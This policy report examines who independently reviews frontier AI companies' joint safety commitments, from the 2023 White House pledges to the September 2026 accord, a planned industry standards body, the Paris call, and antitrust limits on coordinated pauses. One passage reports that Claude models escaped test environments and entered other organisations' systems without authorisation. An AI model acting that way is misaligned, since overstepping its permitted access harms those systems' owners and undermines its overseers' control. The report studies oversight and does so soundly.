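# Independent Review of AI Companies' Joint Safety Commitments

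## What AI companies have promised together, and who checks it

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. These companies compete for customers, staff and investment, but since 2023 they have also made voluntary safety promises together, sometimes at a government's request and sometimes on their own initiative. Independent review would mean that a body that neither belongs to the companies nor gains from them examines the promises or checks whether the companies keep them. A government agency or a private organisation could do this. As of December 2026, no single institution does it for the whole industry, and developers, legislators, competition authorities and scholars disagree about whether one should.

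### What counts as a joint commitment

A joint commitment is a safety rule or promise that several competing developers adopt together. A company's own safety policy is different because the company writes it alone and can change it alone. On 12 September 2026, for example, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company would give outside testers permanent, employee-level access. He called the step unilateral in the announcement, which appears in ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). In the accompanying essay he urged the whole industry to slow down, but the promise about access bound only Anthropic.

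A technical standard describes how to do or measure something. It might set out how to test a model for dangerous biological knowledge, so that two laboratories running the test get comparable results. A company doesn't have to follow a standard unless it has promised to or a law requires it.

Unlike a voluntary promise, a law binds companies that never agreed to it, and the state can punish those that disobey. The Australian government announced on 10 November 2026 that it would legislate duties much like those companies have been promising voluntarily. Frontier developers operating in Australia would have to allow independent evaluation of their models and report incidents rapidly. As the law firm Piper Alderman explains in *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a new regulator would enforce the duties with "significant penalties", though the government has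 not yet published a bill.

Governments can also make demands without legislating. In September 2026 the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", and 22 political leaders endorsed it, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The leaders wanted developers to accept independent evaluation and mandatory testing before release. The call was not a joint commitment, because no developer promised anything in it.

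This debate often involves two kinds of outside reviewer. An evaluator tests the model itself, for instance by trying to get it to carry out a cyberattack. An auditor checks a company's practices against a standard, including whether the company ran the tests it said it would and whether anyone acted on the results. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, also tests frontier models. A reviewer has a financial stake if it, or the body it works for, gains or loses money depending on the outcome of the review, for example through shares in the developer or a fee that depends on a favourable report.

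### Three jobs for a reviewer

Suppose five developers agree not to release a model until outsiders have tested whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. "Reviewing" this agreement could mean any of three jobs.

One job for a reviewer is to approve the rule before it takes effect. The reviewer asks whether the test is demanding enough and whether the rule does anything besides protect the public. This approval has force only if the reviewer can reject or change the rule.

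The reviewer also checks compliance by looking at whether each developer had its models tested before release and whether the testers had what they needed. This work is ongoing because developers keep releasing new models, and it depends on access to models, records and staff.

The last is to decide disputes. For example, one of the five might release a model without a test, arguing that it is only a small update of a model that has already passed, and the evaluator might disagree. Somebody then has to hear the developer's side, rule on what "a model" means in the agreement, and decide the consequences.

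One body can do all three jobs, but doing one does little to accomplish the others. For example, an auditor will correctly report full compliance when a developer follows a rule, even if the rule is weak.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

AI companies made their first large joint commitment in Washington in 2023. In May, President Joe Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. In July, Biden convened those four companies with Amazon, Inflection and Meta to announce pledges on safety, security and trust, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. The pledges included having their systems tested before release, partly by independent experts, and reporting publicly on what the systems could and could not do. In September, the White House announced commitments from eight more companies,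 including Cohere and Nvidia, in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

Each company chose its own outside experts. No agency had the job of checking the pledges, and the companies faced no penalty for breaking them. A year later, Brandie Nonnecke, who directed a technology policy centre at the University of California, Berkeley, said in *AI companies promised the White House to self regulate one year* that without comprehensive federal legislation, the most the United States could do was demand that the companies follow through.

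After signing, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit through which developers discuss and work on AI safety and share research and practices. Because the Forum belongs to the industry, its findings about its members do not meet the definition of independent review.

The next joint commitment came in May 2024, when sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish its own safety framework naming the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. The companies set their own thresholds. They also promised some openness towards governments and other outsiders, but they gave no outside body the power to reject a threshold as too lax and agreed on no penalty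 for breaking the commitments.

### The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the two-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. The White House published it as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", because Trump had ordered federal agencies that day to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Infosecurity Magazine lists the company signatories as Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Amodei of Anthropic and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

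Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of controls and audits:

1. internal controls that monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, with attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats;
2. an internal team that makes sure those controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
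3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work;
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the other layers and receives their reports.

The first layer also covers models that hack or enter technical systems in ways their makers did not intend. That wording came after Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, having reached the internet from test environments. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed testing incidents of their own.

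The accord is a real promise, but it is loosely worded, and some sentences bind the companies more firmly than others. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the accord introduces its four layers with the verb "should". The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* uses "mandates" and "required", but those are the news agency's words. The same article quotes the accord's closing passage, in which the signatories wrote that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not a law ever requires it.

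Only the external auditor in the third layer comes close to independent review, since the internal team and the board committee both belong to the company. The accord names no auditor. A company is to "partner with" one, which lets it choose, and the third layer includes no test of who counts as independent. The auditor checks only whether the controls are "operating as intended", meaning as the company intended. Two developers with very different controls could both pass, because the auditor has no mandate to judge whether the controls are strict enough. In terms of the three jobs, the auditor checks compliance, but nobody approves the rules. The companies did agree to meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices, but they gave no outside body a say over the results.

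Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". Asked about harm, he said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would catch bad actors. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices and would be a more natural agency to handle a company's broken promise. Auditors report the problems they find to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires anyone to tell the public or the government.

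The signatories wrote that turning the four layers into law may make sense over time, and Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was a start.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Five days before the signing, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on a more ambitious plan. According to people familiar with the matter, the three companies hoped to launch a new standards body, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. OpenAI had already confirmed the talks on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea goes back to a July proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who expected most of the funding to come from industry.

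SAFA would be a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), a private body, funded by an industry, that writes and enforces rules for its members. Its model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the SRO for American brokerage firms. FINRA works under a government agency, and the three companies at first wanted federal oversight for SAFA too. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, that version stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The fullest account of the plan is from the Chinese financial press. According to 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, Zuckerberg and Huang had publicly opposed new regulation, and the White House then told the three companies to reach agreement within the industry before the government intervened further.

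SAFA would support third-party testing before a model's release and write rules for reporting safety and security incidents. It would also spell out what the companies must do to honour their existing voluntary promises, giving those promises the measurable content they have so far lacked. Finally, it would certify auditors. Certification matters for the White House Accord because each signatory must find an external auditor or evaluator and has no common list to choose from.

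The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself, or how it would divide that work with CAISI, which some members consider short of resources. Membership was also unsettled. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, would probably fall outside the first round of assessments, but that SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough.

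Under the reported plan, SAFA or auditors it has certified would review the companies, and a working group formed by those same companies is choosing SAFA's first leaders. The names under discussion include Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, Biden's former science adviser. For scientific adviser, the working group has considered Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation group METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The working group had not yet approached everyone on its list. The companies have not set out any enforcement powers, so it is unknown what would happen to a member that broke the rules.

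One news aggregator has carried a report that SAFA has formally launched. No confirmation had emerged by early December 2026, so this section still treats SAFA as a plan.

### The Paris call of November 2026

Governments as well as companies signed the most recent joint commitment, a declaration known as the Paris call for AI safety and security. It came at the end of a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron of France held on 9 November 2026 with about fifty participants, some of them by video. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that they included executives from seven companies and the US Treasury secretary.

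The official lists of signatories do not match. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states, ten companies and four civil society organisations, and notes that the list is still growing. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated a day later, lists nine states, including Japan and the United Kingdom, but only nine companies, leaving out Sakana AI. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere and Hugging Face are on both lists. The wording also differs on a point directly relevant to review, as the Dutch version adds "verification" to the matters on which the signatories want immediate results.

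The declaration contains two promises about outside review. All signatories committed to strict compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", under the oversight of those authorities and with independent third-party evaluation. Of these commitments, this one comes closest to giving a public body the job of approving the rules. But in a country whose authorities have neither set nor recognised any standards, signatories have none to comply with. The second promise, which applies to developers, is weaker. They will support evaluation by "qualified independent evaluators" where this is appropriate and proportionate to the risk, and in a way "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer could fairly read that last condition as permission to continue its current practices.

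Other parts are more concrete. Developers promised to disclose their models' known risks and to build mechanisms for shutting a model down, including during training and internal use. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a standard format and collect them in a public repository, which would let outsiders compare results across developers. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

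The declaration includes no procedure for choosing evaluators, no criteria for who is qualified, and no body to decide disputes. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's communiqué gave no timetable or system of sanctions, and BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. Neither the United States nor China has signed. Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, all parties to the White House Accord, are also absent from both lists, so Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies to have signed in both Washington and Paris.

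## The argument for a reviewer with nothing to gain

Under the White House Accord, developers set their own standards and hire their own auditors. The case for bringing in someone with no stake in the outcome starts from the rivalry between those developers. It has five premises:

1. A developer that spends more on safety than its rivals loses ground to them.
2. A joint rule removes that penalty, because every developer bears the same cost.
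3. Companies that write and police their own joint rule gain by making it lax, leaving it unenforced or aiming it at competitors.
4. A reviewer with no financial stake lacks those motives.
5. Such a reviewer can get enough knowledge and power to correct the fault.

The argument needs all five premises. For example, if careful developers don't fall behind less careful ones, each can be careful alone and nobody needs a joint rule. If an outsider can't learn enough to judge the rule, the outsider's honesty won't help.

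### The cost of being careful alone

Anthropic has stated the first premise most clearly, and has acted on it. Its original safety policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, and that some of the four companies had made their pledges depend on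 what competitors did.

A company that wants to move faster has an obvious reason to blame its rivals, so these statements are weak evidence by themselves. Anthropic's own experience also only partly supports its argument. Anthropic concedes in the policy that the situation it describes there "has not yet arisen". In the post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had introduced its current safeguards against chemical and biological misuse unilaterally and "at reasonable costs". The three developers with the best grades in the index, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also build the most capable models. That may only mean that rich companies can afford safety teams, but their spending on safety has not put them behind.

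The premise is more plausible for expensive measures, such as a long pause or security strong enough to keep out a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND calls the highest level of security "currently not possible" and expects that achieving it would require help from national security agencies.

Some critics of joint rules would reply that carelessness already loses companies money, because customers leave and victims sue. Businesses don't want software that leaks their data, and the Future of Life Institute describes a growing number of wrongful-death suits against companies including OpenAI and Google over chatbots that allegedly encouraged users to harm themselves. This pressure works best when the victim is a customer or can identify the company responsible, which is less likely in the disasters that joint commitments mostly concern.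 Someone who dies in an epidemic started with the use of a model was probably never a customer of its developer. The family's lawyers would struggle to show which model was used, and the damages could exceed everything the company owns.

### What a joint rule changes

Suppose two developers each need three more weeks to test a model properly. If only one waits, the other reaches customers first. Neither is at a disadvantage if both wait, but each would do better still by secretly skipping the tests while the other waited. A joint rule therefore removes the disadvantage of waiting only if each developer can tell that the other is following it.

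An appendix to Anthropic's policy lists commitments that depend on competitors. Anthropic will match the protections of rivals with highly capable models, and delay its own models until it has done so, if it has strong evidence that every such rival can make a convincing case that it has contained catastrophic risk. Anthropic says it will often lack the information to know whether this condition holds. No developer would willingly give that information to a competitor, but an outside body with access to every developer could supply it. This is a reason for independent review even if all the companies are honest.

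A joint rule also does not bind companies that never sign it. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have said they could support slowing or pausing development, but, as the Future of Life Institute points out, only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on verifiable terms. The proposals do not settle what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. If a rule binds only American companies, complying with it does not put them behind one another, but they could still fall behind companies elsewhere. That hardly matters for a test that takes little time or money, but it could matter a great deal for a pause of several months.

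### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses three ways companies can undermine a rule they wrote for their common good. Poor performers may join to hide among good ones, which economists call adverse selection. Members may sign up and then skip the work because nobody can see whether they do it (moral hazard). Others may enjoy the industry's improved reputation while leaving the effort to their competitors (free riding).

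Researchers have studied these problems most closely in the American chemical industry. After an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, public opinion turned against the whole chemical industry. In 1989 the American industry's trade association created Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for pollution. Members assessed their own progress once a year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had expelled nobody for falling short.

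In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether this worked. They used the emissions data that American factories must report to the government, covering 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. Then they estimated how much a plant of a given size and branch of the industry would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

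Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, as adverse selection would predict. Members then improved more slowly than non-members, but the gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. That stricter test depends on the small number of firms that joined or left after 1990, so it has little power to detect an effect in either direction. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully than others, which would have made them look dirtier. The study is therefore good evidence that the programme did not speed up improvement among its members, but it does not show convincingly that the programme slowed them down. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period.

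King and Lenox also warned that a programme like this can act as a "smoke screen". If every firm displays the same badge, outsiders find it harder to tell the careful firms from the careless ones. A member sued after an accident can point to the programme as proof that it followed accepted practice. A weak joint rule could therefore undermine the liability that some critics would prefer to rely on.

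The industry later adopted the kind of outside review an advocate might recommend. By 2002 it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005, every member needed third-party certification. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that, on average, certification had no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no statistically significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. Accidents are rare, so they could have missed a modest benefit.

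These results count against the simplest version of the argument, that adding an outside checker is enough. One likely explanation is that the certifiers were checking the wrong thing. The original codes required firms to have a programme for reducing waste but didn't set how much to cut, so a certifier could confirm that a plant had a programme even if it polluted as much as before. The White House Accord has a similar weakness, because its auditors check only that a company's controls work as the company intended.

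### Why peer review took hold in nuclear power

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the strongest counterexample to the claim that companies police themselves badly. American nuclear operators founded it after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and they fund it. INPO sends teams to inspect and grade its members' plants. It has 300 staff and about 60 people on loan from the industry, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026).

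King and Lenox cite the scholar Joseph Rees, who judged INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. James Ellis, who led the institute, has pointed to improved plant performance. In the 1980s, a typical American reactor produced about 63% of its potential annual output and shut down automatically about seven times a year. By the time Ellis spoke, output had reached around 91% and the average reactor had no automatic shutdowns, as World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports. Equipment and federal regulation also changed over those decades, and there is no comparison group, so nobody can say how much of the improvement INPO caused.

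According to slides that Wallace presented in 2011, some members challenged INPO during its first five years, and INPO had more power after a review by senior executives. Its reports are confidential, but its grades affect what an operator pays for insurance, and its pressure can lead a company to replace executives or shut down a plant. Ellis's slides on why INPO works also list the involvement of chief executives and an exclusive focus on nuclear safety.

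Operators accepted all this partly because the Price-Anderson Act makes American operators in effect insure each other against a major accident. Devanney, a blogger with a low opinion of the federal regulator, argues that this shared financial risk produced better inspectors than the government had, because INPO recruited people who had run plants and knew where to look for problems. On that view, a reviewer with a stake in the outcome can do a better job than a reviewer who has none.

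But INPO also had a government agency behind it. INPO has twice shown its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which in one case ordered a shutdown. Rees called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox add that INPO had few members and that regulation limited the competition between them. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a presidential commission considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling. Its co-chairman said that any such body would be in addition to strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010).

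So companies can gain from policing themselves strictly under certain conditions, but AI developers mostly don't meet them. They compete for the same customers and have no shared insurance scheme, and no federal agency inspects them as the NRC inspects reactors. They do share a reputation, so a disaster at one company could bring harsh rules for all of them. But that is a weaker incentive than an insurance bill, and the chemical companies had it too.

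### How AI companies have kept their promises

Nobody has yet compared the conduct of AI companies that signed joint safety commitments with that of companies that did not, as King and Lenox did for the chemical industry. The best evidence comes from scorecards.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the sixteen companies that had signed the 2023 pledges by the time Apple joined in July 2024. They broke the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the trained parameters that a thief would need in order to copy a model. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero on that pledge, and the average was 17%. (The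 paper gives 22.9% in another place, which can't be right, because the other five companies scored at most two-thirds each.)

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may have good reason to keep quiet about its security. Some of the high scores are unreliable too. Fourteen companies got full marks for helping people recognise AI-generated images and sound, many of them because they don't make models that produce either. So more than a year after most companies had signed, outsiders still could not tell which promises the companies had kept.

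Anyone can check whether a company kept its Seoul promise to publish a safety framework. In February 2025, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the sixteen original signatories, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not done everything they promised. More companies signed later, and by November 2025, eight of twenty signatories still had not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

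*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The bar was deliberately high for a young industry, and the researchers graded documents rather than conduct. But they also calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied the best provision any of the twelve had written on each point, so companies could have promised much more without inventing anything.

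Some frameworks became weaker over time. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind's revised framework allowed it to consider "marginal risk increases relative to competitors" when deciding whether to release a model. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely" make a threat possible. Under clauses like the last two, when one developer becomes less careful, the others may do the same without breaking their own rules.

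This evidence fits the prediction that companies left to themselves will write lax rules and not enforce them, but it does not establish why. Rules may also be lax because the science of measuring AI risk is immature, and the 2023 pledges were vague even though the White House issued the text. There is less evidence that developers use joint rules against competitors, although AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* reports that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission has called their safety campaign a way to lock rivals out.

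### Motives other than money

A reviewer with no financial stake cannot profit from a lax rule. Anthropic already applies a version of this standard when it chooses outsiders to review its risk reports. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people doing the work may have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff. Anthropic also does not want reviewers whose revenue depends entirely on it and similar developers.

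But people have other reasons to bias a judgement. The Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI risk, and two months after it published its grades it signed a letter asking the Senate for binding safety rules. So did Encode, an advocacy group whose president was one of the seven experts who had awarded the grades. This doesn't make the grades wrong, but a developer could fairly object if its official reviewer had lobbied for tighter control of its business. Helping a developer can also create a conflict. SaferAI, which produced the study of the Seoul frameworks, had contributed to the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third. Its researchers disclosed this, so readers can allow for it.

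INPO raises a different difficulty. Its members were strict because they would have had to help pay for another member's accident. A neutral reviewer has no such stake, so it needs some other reason to work hard, such as a legal duty or a reputation it could lose. The fourth premise is therefore true but incomplete, because removing the financial stake removes one strong motive to go easy on the companies without supplying a motive to be thorough.

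An honest reviewer can even make matters worse. If an auditor reports that a company follows a weak rule, the public may hear only that the company passed. The Accord's timetable makes this a practical concern. According to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the signatories have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before those standards exist.

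A company can get undeserved credit from a review, and how much depends on what the reviewer is allowed to say. Anthropic commissions a roughly annual check on whether it followed its own procedures, but the check doesn't assess whether those procedures made anything safer. Its reviews of risk reports are more demanding. Reviewers are to comment publicly on the overall level of risk and on any of the company's claims they disagree with, and they may publish anything that isn't confidential. A reviewer with that freedom can say that a company followed its rule but that the rule is too weak.

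### Whether an outsider can know enough and do enough

King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", but warned that becoming informed could be very difficult. Their own study was possible only because American law makes factories report their emissions, and AI developers have no comparable measure of harm to report. Anthropic says its models pass most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not show that the risk is high. Laboratory trials would be more informative, but they take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Neutrality alone would not let an outsider settle a question that a developer with full access to its own model cannot.

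A reviewer can answer simpler questions, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised and whether the people who approved a release had seen the results. Even these answers depend on how the company worded its promise. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes three approaches. A reviewer can grade the commitments as written, which leaves a lot open to interpretation. Or someone can first translate them into specific controls that a reviewer can look for, or into a scale of how mature the company's processes are. Specific controls are easier to follow and to check. But the company, or a firm it has hired, would identify or design those controls, and so would decide in practice what its promise meant.

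The more a reviewer insists on having no ties to the industry, the fewer experts it can recruit, which is also a constraint. Many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that build them, or used to, and some own shares in those companies. INPO borrows staff from the operators it inspects because they know how nuclear plants run.

The certification of chemical plants suggests that knowledge achieves little without power. In a later Tuck School of Business essay, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King wrote that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation. They also tend to have impartial checks on compliance and a forum for changing the rules.

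Penalties can backfire, however, if companies remain free to choose their own promises. Stelling and colleagues note that California's law on frontier AI allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published framework. A developer can reduce that risk by following its framework, or by rewriting it to promise less. To stop the rewriting, a reviewer would need the power to reject the new text as well as power over compliance.

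Some advocates think even that would be too little, because government should write the rules itself. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) made this case to Senate leaders on 16 September 2026, in a letter co-signed by nineteen other organisations, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies. The coalition argued that voluntary commitments reach only as far as the companies allow. Citing that summer's incidents with AI agents and the accounts of several whistleblowers, it asked Congress to let "the government, not AI companies" set binding safety standards. It also asked for mandatory, independent audits and for states to remain free to pass stricter laws.

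The coalition is right that a reviewer with a veto can block a bad rule but can't supply a missing one. For instance, if no developer proposes any restriction on how it uses powerful models inside the company, the reviewer has nothing to reject. But officials who write rules need the same scarce expertise as reviewers, and legislation takes time, while a reviewer could start work on the promises that already exist. The coalition's plan would also still need independent review, since somebody would have to check that developers obeyed the government's standards.

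Anthropic's policy is closer to the coalition's position than one might expect from a developer. Under its ideal arrangement, third parties would govern all the relevant frontier developers and decide whether their safety arguments are adequate, possibly through national regulation. In the shorter term, standards bodies and auditors would do this by voluntary agreement. The coalition says voluntary agreements will keep falling short unless Congress adds binding standards.

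## When a safety agreement between rivals breaks competition law

A joint safety rule is an agreement between competitors, and American courts are suspicious of such agreements whatever their purpose. A developer that joins one takes on a legal risk it would avoid by acting alone. The size of the risk depends on what the companies agree to do. Rivals can usually agree legally on how to test a model, but they may break the law if they agree to delay its release, even for good reasons.

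### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any business contract restrains somebody's trade, so the Supreme Court reads the section as covering only unreasonable restraints. Section 1 also requires an agreement, so a company that decides by itself to hold back a model doesn't violate it, even if its rivals then do the same for their own reasons.

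Courts use two main tests. One, the per se rule, covers "naked" agreements, which do nothing except suppress competition. Examples are agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. A court condemns these agreements without asking what the companies hoped to achieve, because they nearly always harm customers.

Most other agreements fall under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can then try to show that it also helps competition, for instance by making a new product possible. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved the same benefit with a milder restriction.

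Deciding which test to use is sometimes hard. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about college football, the Supreme Court said that limits on output are ordinarily illegal per se. It applied the rule of reason anyway, because teams can't play each other unless they agree on some rules. The college sports association still lost, because its rule limited how many games appeared on television and the Court did not accept that the sport needed the limit.

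The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) both enforce Section 1, but only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges. Private plaintiffs bring most antitrust suits, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), and those who win collect three times their losses. If a court found that a joint slowdown had cost ten million subscribers $2 a month each for six months, their losses would be $120 million, and the developers would owe them $360 million.

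### Why safety is a weak defence

The National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics forbade members to bid against each other on price. When the government sued, the society argued that price competition would lead to bad engineering and endanger the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court called this defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Court reasoned that Congress had already chosen competition, so competitors could not defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself was harmful. It did not decide whether cheap engineering was dangerous.

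After that ruling, even the rule of reason offers limited help to a safety agreement, because a court using it weighs only effects on competition. The court is unlikely to weigh the lives a delay might save against the harm to customers who wait longer for a better product. One of the unnamed antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thought that enforcement agencies should not attempt this balancing either. The expert argued that if officials accept one social goal as an excuse for suppressing competition, many others could be used the same way.

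Companies can sometimes argue that a safety agreement helps competition. Customers can't easily tell a secure model from an insecure one, so a shared test with published results would help them choose and would reward the developers that did well. The same argument works for incident reports, but it is much harder to make for a slowdown, which gives customers less of what they are paying for.

In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), Felstead doubts that courts would accept that competition is too dangerous for a particular industry, even frontier AI. Frontier AI might be different in kind because its risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not party to any transaction, so a court might be more lenient towards a closely monitored pause. But a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer, and the court still rejected the society's rule.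 Developers would have to persuade a court that the scale of the danger makes a legal difference.

### Who gets to vote on a safety standard

A safety standard also restrains trade, because products that fail it become harder to sell. Courts still usually judge standards under the rule of reason, and how an organisation writes them can affect the outcome. The leading example is *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988), which concerned pipes that protect electrical wiring in buildings.

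The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, publishes an electrical code that many state and local governments adopt as law. In 1980 it considered approving plastic pipes, which were cheaper to install than steel ones. There was scientific reason to worry that burning plastic might give off toxic fumes. But Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel pipe, and other steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic, rather than leave the question to the experts. The recruits included employees, sales agents and a sales director's wife. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

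The maker of the plastic pipe sued and won. Allied Tube argued that because governments would adopt the code, it had only been lobbying, which the law protects. The Supreme Court rejected that defence, although the steel companies had technically followed the association's rules. It added that private safety standards can benefit competition when they rest on "objective expert judgments" and procedures keep members with an economic interest from biasing the result.

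That remark is useful guidance for the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic controlled its vote on a rule that made openly downloadable models much harder to release, developers of those models could compare themselves to the plastic-pipe makers, even if the danger were real. The companies would have a stronger defence if independent scientists had decided the question on published evidence, after hearing the open developers' objections. But even a fair decision by neutral experts could not make a price-fixing scheme lawful, and it might not make an agreement to limit output lawful either.

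### A coordinated pause

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett worked out in detail how developers might stop work together in *Coordinated pausing* (2023). Their scheme has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on that model and similar ones.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models too.
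4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability, and developers put safeguards in place.
5. Developers resume work once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

Developers would also hold back related research while they paused. The third step causes most of the legal trouble. For instance, if one company found that its model could design a dangerous virus, its competitors would have to stop too, including any whose models had passed every test.

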